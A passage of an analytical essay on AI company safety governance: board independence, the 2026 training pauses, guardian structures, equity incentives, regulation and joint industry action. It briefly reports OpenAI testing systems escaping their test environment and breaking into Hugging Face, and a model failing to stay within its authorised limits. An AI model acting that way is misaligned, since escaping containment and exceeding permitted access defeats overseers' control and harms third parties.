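The low scores are consistent with competitive pressure but don't prove it. A risk officer and a team of auditors cost very little compared with training a new model, so a large developer seems unlikely to lose customers by appointing them. Managers may avoid these appointments because they prefer to keep their freedom. Stelling and colleagues also note that managing risk from advanced AI is a new field, although companies could copy governance practices from other industries.

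The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Competition may be the cause, but a company might also withdraw a commitment because it had proved impractical. Outsiders cannot tell which happened if the company doesn't give its reasons.

Scores for documents are a poor measure of how independent a board is in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. Written powers may also fail when a board uses them, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, and a company may supervise risks better than its policy suggests. Written rules still help an employee or regulator show that a company has broken its word.

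### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some work in 2026 during a run of security incidents. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report that in one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI's testing systems escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused, for two weeks, training intended to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In late September it paused training and other work involving tools on its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

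Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

| Company | What it held back | Who decided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
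| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training, and a large training run until 28 August | Announced by the company; the board's part is unclear | Lost training time |
| OpenAI, September | Work on its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced or reported as a company decision; the committee's part is unclear | A postponed product and lost training time; no published sum |
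| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Announced by the company; the board's and Trust's parts are unclear | Several weeks of some training; no published sum |
| Meta | A Muse model | Explained by Zuckerberg, who controls the company | A delayed product; no published sum |

#### Who made the decisions

None of these cases clearly shows a board or safety committee overruling management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have advised on or approved the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, but managers may equally have decided first and told the committee afterwards. At Anthropic, managers normally make decisions under the safety policy, so a pause would not necessarily require a board vote.

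Meta also delayed a model, although it has no special safety governance, so we can't assume that such governance led the other two companies to pause. Managers at any company have reason to hold back a system that might attack other people's computers, because the company could face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers.

#### Whether staff, customers or investors left

There are no published figures for how many people or customers left because of a pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after the first pause ended. Its September pause was a harder test because rivals did not pause. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

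Even so, investors did not appear to abandon OpenAI. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported the same day that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. These reports came too soon to show any lasting damage from the delay.

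Anthropic's listing succeeded less than three months after the company announced its own pause. Its revenue grew more slowly than usual in the third quarter, but pausing some training in August would mainly affect later models. Jacob Coxon, the best-known person to resign from Anthropic that September, wanted more caution.

The pauses are good evidence against the strongest version of the general claim, because they show that a large AI company can stop some of its work for weeks without losing most of its staff or its ability to raise money. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a long delay that managers oppose. Employees could expect these pauses to end soon, and they had less reason to move when several leading developers were having similar problems.

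A model that exceeds its authorised limits may also serve customers poorly, so holding it back can protect future revenue. The first premise is more likely to hold when a model works well for paying customers and most of the danger falls on other people. None of the 2026 pauses is a clear example of a company accepting a large loss in that situation.

They also came after systems had caused harm. Cahoon and Sparacino summarise an argument by David Hoffman, a professor, that the July incident was a governance failure and that internal review boards are not enough. Stopping after an accident may be sensible, but an effective safety board should also prevent some accidents.

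### Ownership and other causes of weak oversight

A safety-minded organisation can fail to gain independence even when its staff are not threatening to leave, as happened at Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, including a kind used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

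This was more than a year before ChatGPT's release set off the current race. Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its work, so it did not have to persuade customers or researchers to punish the board. Ownership is therefore a simpler explanation than the four premises.

Competition may still have influenced Google. It had commercial reasons to keep valuable research under its control, and in 2023, after ChatGPT threatened its business, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Without competitors, Google might have had less reason to bring DeepMind's research so close to its products, but it could still have refused DeepMind's request.

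If another funder had offered DeepMind's leaders enough money and computing power to start again with a strong safety board, they could have threatened to leave unless Google gave them more independence. Anthropic's founders had that kind of support when they left OpenAI. Competition for talent can therefore help both people who want stronger safety governance and people who want to escape it.

Founder control can also weaken safety governance without competition. Meta never had an independent safety board, so competition can't have removed one, though it may persuade Zuckerberg to move faster. At Anthropic, the founders' voting power could limit the Long-Term Benefit Trust even if the company had no serious rivals.

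A board may also lack the knowledge to make good decisions. Weiss separates "conflict costs", which arise when decision-makers benefit from something that harms society, from "competence costs", which arise when they misjudge a product's risks or benefits. Independent directors reduce conflict costs but may increase competence costs, because even a director with excellent technical training will usually know less about an unreleased system than the founders who work on it every day. Expertise in law or public policy may matter more than technical training when the danger lies in how people would use the system.

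Poor legal design can also weaken oversight. In a paper abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's 2025 structure creates real friction "but fires on the wrong triggers". He points out that Delaware created the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI used it to make room for profit in an organisation that already had a mission. If he is right, some of the legal protections could fail even when staff and investors are content to stay.

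If competition is the main cause of weak oversight, a board should find it easier to impose delays when its company is far ahead than when rivals are close. If the main causes are ownership, lack of knowledge or bad legal design, oversight should stay weak even when the company has a comfortable lead. To compare these explanations, researchers would need to know which decisions boards considered and rejected, but companies rarely publish that information.

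### What so few companies can show

Only OpenAI and Anthropic combine guardians, outside investors and a leading position in AI. Weiss considers two firms too few to separate the effects of their rules from the effects of their other characteristics, so he tests the logic of their structures instead of judging the companies' success. OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman is the only open fight so far between one of these boards and most of the company's staff. Even if such boards would win 60% of those fights in the long run, there would be a 40% chance of the board losing the first one.

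OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent examples of how competition affects safety governance. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and depend on some of the same cloud suppliers. If investors or employees at one company learn that pressure works, those at the other can learn it too.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) faces a similar problem in comparing six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Oversight looks weaker where the AI is more capable, but those cases also tend to have weaker institutions. Rost concludes that six cases can suggest a pattern but cannot show what causes it. At AI companies, competition, model capability and the amount of money at stake have grown together, so their effects are just as hard to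 separate.

Single cases can still disprove absolute claims. The 2023 crisis showed that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive without being able to make the dismissal last, and the 2026 pauses showed that a company can slow down without quickly collapsing. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, but leaves Anthropic's future open.

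We also see only the companies that survived and the conflicts that became public. A start-up that lost its funding because it was too careful might never become well known enough to study. A board that quietly persuades managers to delay a dangerous model may leave no public evidence, which would make boards look weaker than they are. A board that keeps quiet because it fears a walkout may leave none either, which would hide some of the pressure on boards.

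The most informative case would be a board that imposed a long, expensive safety delay against its managers' wishes while rivals kept releasing better models. OpenAI's board openly defied its managers in 2023, but the dispute was not clearly about a safety delay. In 2026 the companies delayed work for safety reasons without any visible conflict between directors and managers.

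## Ways to strengthen a safety board, and their limits

A board that wants to impose a long safety delay needs staff, customers and investors to put up with it. A reform can help by making it less attractive for them to leave, by reducing the damage if they do, or by giving them less reason to go. Several well-known proposals do little of this, because their designers were mainly worried about shareholders' votes or managers' conduct.

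### Stronger insulation from investors

Nobody outside OpenAI's board could dismiss its directors in 2023, yet they agreed to reinstate Sam Altman within five days of firing him. Stronger protection from dismissal would not have kept the staff from leaving. It may also make investors quicker to withhold money, since they cannot vote directors out.

Fried and Reiter argue that full insulation can also do harm. They agree with the usual criticism that mission guardians may do too little because the company needs money and staff, but they think guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss guardians, and no pay scheme can reliably reward them for a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

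#### The Ben & Jerry's case

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the ice-cream maker's social mission and brand integrity. Nine of the 11 seats went to directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, according to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

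In July 2021 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, decided not to renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders, and under Israeli law he could not stop selling there while still selling in Israel. At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, although the company had also just published disappointing results.

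The directors' attempt to end the sales helped lead to a settlement in June 2022, in which Unilever gave the licensee, who had sued, the rights to sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. They challenged these changes in court. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed large parts of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Varona (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Suit Against Magnum Trimmed, But Not Tossed*, reports that the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims. In September Magnum, Mittal's opponent in the dispute, accused her of "abusive, discriminatory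 and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman's dismissal put investors' whole stake at risk, and he ended up staying while Murati and Sutskever, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, and doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis.

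#### A power to remove the guardians

Their preferred safeguard is the one Anthropic had before its listing, which let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic never published the threshold. If it was two-thirds of the votes, stockholders with slightly more than a third could protect the guardians by not voting to dismiss them, and if it was 85%, slightly more than 15% would be enough. Anthropic's legal advisers said the threshold would rise over time, as the technology became more powerful.

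Fried and Reiter expect that investors would not dismiss guardians when humanity is really in danger, partly because doing so would look terrible and might prompt the government to intervene. Investors would dismiss guardians they thought unreasonable, and guardians who knew this would avoid decisions that nearly every investor opposed.

Such a power can reduce investors' need to leave, because they can vote instead, but it does so by making the board give way sooner. Fried and Reiter accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. It also relies on investors to recognise real danger when the evidence will often be uncertain and the cost of a delay obvious.

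Anthropic's charter also contained a milder check. In April 2026, some decisions required either the votes of at least 61% of the directors or the consent of one director chosen by certain investors. The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the board, so they needed another director's support on those matters. Such a rule makes it harder for a safety board to act, but a decision with wider support is also less likely to provoke a walkout.

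According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Trust since the listing. Employees who dislike a safety decision may therefore be able to vote against the Trust instead of resigning. The company would avoid a walkout, but the decision would still be overturned.

#### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases of fully insulated guardians. One of those arrangements worked tolerably for 20 years. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so he was not a complete outsider, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

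The directors' motives matter more than Fried and Reiter allow. They concede that OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman and that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics, but reply that investors suffered either way. That is a good answer for someone deciding whether to buy shares, but someone designing a safety board needs to know whether the directors failed while pursuing their mission or because they had strayed from it. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli dispute lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which suggests that a narrower and clearer mission might have prevented the trouble.

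The two boards also lost for different reasons. Unilever could bypass the Ben & Jerry's directors because it controlled operations and could transfer the Israeli business. OpenAI's directors had full formal control but lost when the staff threatened to leave. One could as easily conclude from the Ben & Jerry's case that guardians need more power.

The claim that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their mission is hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened had they done nothing. Sutskever already wanted Altman gone and might have left anyway.

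Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to repeat the crisis soon, partly because key engineers could take an abandoned project to another company or start their own. If that is right, the threat of engineers leaving already restrains guardians whom investors cannot dismiss, and a formal power to remove them would restrain them further.

### Pay and finance that reward safety

If equity makes staff impatient with safety, a company could change what the equity rewards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests performance share units, which usually pay out a variable number of shares after three years. Companies have already tied executives' pay to goals such as lower carbon emissions. An AI company could give staff more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

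In the earlier example, the company needed $1 million to keep one employee through a six-month delay. Instead of cash, it could give her about 14% more shares. The other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

The extra shares would also make a group departure less likely. In the earlier example of a run, everyone would leave if they expected at least 40% of their colleagues to go, and a four-month delay lowered that threshold to 25%. A 25% bonus would raise it back to 40%, ignoring the small loss of value from issuing new shares. The bonus would not help if employees already expected half their colleagues to leave, because the shares would be worth little in a company that had lost its staff.

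#### Who measures safety, and when

Whoever measures safety under such a scheme decides how much staff earn. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns against giving this job to a board that might itself drift towards profit, and suggests using an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The listing complicates that idea because, if employees can help overrule the Trust, they would have some power over the people who set their bonuses.

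Rewarding staff for meeting safety goals can encourage the wrong behavior. If everyone loses shares when an accident is reported, employees have a reason not to report it. If the company rewards completed safety tests, managers can choose easy ones. A bonus for accepting a delay ordered by the board is easier to check, but it rewards staff for waiting whether or not the delay made the model safer.

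Harms that take years to appear are harder to deter. Biased results or a copyright violation may come to light quickly, but a researcher whose shares vest in three years loses none of them if her work contributes to a disaster in ten. The company could make her wait ten years for the shares, but few researchers would accept that when Google and Meta have offered shares that vest within months.

#### Bonds that depend on the mission

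*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also describes two kinds of debt that would make it expensive for a company to abandon its mission.

A company has to repay **corporate social responsibility bonds** only if it misses its social goals. If it borrows $1 billion this way, dropping the goals would cost it $1 billion, which would deter it only if it expected to gain less than that. Buyers who see a 10% chance that the company will drop its goals can expect to get back only $100 million. The other $900 million is in effect a gift, and it grows as they trust the company more.

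**Flexible low-yield paper** is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If the existing owners hold 100 shares and the loan would turn into 25 new ones, their stake would fall from 100% to 80%. Ignoring the cancelled debt, they would gain from abandoning the mission only if this raised the company's value by more than 25%.

Either kind of debt needs a clear test of when the company has abandoned its mission. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how hard such a test would be to write. The company argued that the change served its mission, and a bondholder who disagreed would have had to persuade a judge.

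The money from these bonds would let a company pay staff in cash. A product delay does not reduce a salary, so employees would have less reason to object to it. But they would also have no unvested shares to lose by leaving. To give them a reason to stay, the company could promise cash that they forfeit if they leave too early. If the company set that money aside, the promise would also protect it better than shares against a run of departures, because the value of the cash would depend less on how many colleagues stayed.

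The main obstacle is finding buyers, because few investors will accept a low return for the sake of safety, and a private company cannot sell to the general public. Anthropic now can, but it needs enormous sums. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017 (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025), and Anthropic's listing raised about 2,700 times as much.

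### Legal duties on individual companies

#### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. They think the resignations of Sutskever, Leike and other safety staff in 2024 showed that OpenAI's unusual structure was not working. They base the idea on the committees that American listed companies use to oversee audits, pay and the choice of directors.

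The committee would have three members, all independent directors and all experts in AI safety. It would:

- keep up with the risks and benefits of AI, with help from experts inside and outside the company;
- recommend a set of compliance rules to the full board;
- require periodic audits;
- set up a system for holding managers to the rules.

Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost start-ups money they would rather spend on building models, but think the danger justifies it.

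Regular audits would give directors their own evidence. In 2023 OpenAI's outside directors relied heavily on a memo whose screenshots came mostly from one executive. Employees might also accept an unpopular decision more readily if it followed from an audit they already knew about, and so have less reason to leave. But the proposed committee would only make recommendations to the full board, whereas OpenAI's existing committee can halt a release. It also could not compensate employees whose shares had lost value.

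Choosing the members could also create conflicts of interest. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association publish a list of willing experts on its website. But the association represents the investors the committee may have to resist, and many people with the right knowledge work for AI companies or own shares in them.

The proposal also covers only start-ups, so it would not apply to Google or Meta. If Delaware alone required the committee, even a start-up might avoid it by reincorporating in another state, because American companies follow the corporate law of the state where they incorporate. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

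#### Enforcement by attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California already have unusual power over OpenAI. Under the conditions they set in 2025, every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee counts as a safety and security matter. This partly settles who decides what counts as such a matter, because the committee can bring a question under the mission-only rule by acting on it.

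According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general can apparently step in if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission, or if the committee neglects its work. Ordinary investors have much less power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation can fill the empty seats at once.

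Outside enforcement can help a board in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot make a concession may be in a stronger position than one who can. If OpenAI's staff demanded that the directors release an unsafe model and everyone knew the attorneys general would block the release, the staff would gain little by threatening the directors.

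Employees might still leave. The attorneys general cannot make anybody work for OpenAI, and a delay that binds only OpenAI makes its rivals more attractive to employees. The conditions also do not stop directors from resigning under pressure, as most of them did in 2023.

The threat of enforcement also has to be believable, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, the means or the political strength to act.

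### Rules that bind every competitor

Fried and Reiter think guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever the others give up. A rule that applies to every company removes much of that opportunity and also changes the staff's calculation.

Take the employee with $10 million in equity and an $8 million offer from a rival. Her equity loses $500,000 for each month that her company delays. Now suppose that the same rule slows the rival, whose offer consists of shares that lose value too. The board can delay for longer before she does better by leaving:

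longest delay in months = (value of equity − rival's offer) / (monthly loss on equity − monthly loss on rival's offer)

| Monthly loss in the value of the rival's offer | Longest delay she will accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the rule binds only her company | 4 months |
| $200,000 | Nearly 7 months |
| $400,000 | 20 months |
| $500,000 | No limit |

These figures are illustrative, and a rival that paid in cash could still tempt her. But among the measures in this section, a common rule most directly makes leaving less attractive. It doesn't require employees to care about safety or investors to accept a lower return than they could get from another AI company. Customers also have less reason to switch, because the rival's next model is late too.

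#### What the present laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed disclosure or audit rules that cover AI. These rules mostly produce information and do not require companies to wait.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who report serious dangers. They must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and pass those concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter. These quarterly reports may matter most to a board, because they give directors information that managers have not selected.

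New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

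Disclosure can support a board even when no regulator orders a delay. Anthropic has promised to delay in some situations if it has strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, and published frameworks and incident reports could supply some of that evidence. A director who wants to fix a problem before release can also point out that the company would otherwise have to report an incident, and that its rivals have the same duty.

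These laws bind all the large developers that operate in a place, including Google and Meta, which have no mission guardians. They do not make the companies equally careful, because in California each company still writes its own framework. A strict board can therefore commit to more than a lenient one, leaving its company alone with the competitive disadvantage. To remove that difference, a law would have to set a common minimum standard or let a regulator delay every model that fails the same test.

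Some developers say they want binding rules. OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A company can sincerely prefer a common rule to acting alone, but it may also hope to shape the rule or replace stricter state laws.

### Joint action by the companies

Until governments set such a standard, the companies could try to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

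Letting in evaluators was the easiest step and came first. A company that does this gives up some secrecy and convenience but can go on releasing products. Companies would give up far more in a coordinated delay, and neither Altman's promise nor Musk's approval committed their companies to one.

#### Shared evaluators

Outside evaluators could still make a later agreement possible. A board deciding whether to stop has to guess whether its rivals will stop too. An evaluator with access to several companies could check whether each had kept its promises and tell the other boards, without revealing technical secrets.

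How honestly evaluators report can depend on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported falsely that pollution was within the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution.

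AI companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators. A company could then no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Honest evaluators could still miss dangers, because testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord gives Google and Meta something like Fan and Nguyen's committee, although Fan and Nguyen's proposal would leave out both companies.

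The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company that left would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. The three measures also concern supervision, so they don't by themselves slow any company's releases or make a rival's job offer less attractive. A board committee at Meta would still work under Zuckerberg's voting control.

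#### Limits set by competition law

American competition law restricts what AI companies can promise each other. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their products for six months, customers would have less to choose from, and a court could find the agreement illegal even if all three wanted to prevent an accident.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress should make the exception if competition was harmful in some industry.

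Courts have some reason to be suspicious when AI companies discuss safety in private, because the companies could agree to do less safety work. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled the case.

Companies run less legal risk if they share evaluators, publish common tests or warn each other about security incidents. Before they go further, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plan. They cannot agree not to hire each other's researchers, which would be the most direct way to solve the problem of staff leaving. Congress could permit or order a coordinated delay, and an order would also bind companies that refused to join.

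#### Foreign rivals

No agreement among American companies would bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so governments face the same question as the companies' boards of whether to slow down when rivals might not. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. That month his government also announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Discussing incidents could build some trust, but it would not allow either country to check the other's laboratories.

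Foreign competition weakens some parts of a joint slowdown more than others. Customers could switch to a Chinese model within weeks if it were good enough, and a board could still argue that stopping would let a careless rival take the lead. But if all the leading American companies waited together, most of their employees would have nowhere better to go, because few researchers in San Francisco would probably move to China over a six-month delay. The companies could then wait for about as long as their lead over the Chinese developers lasted.
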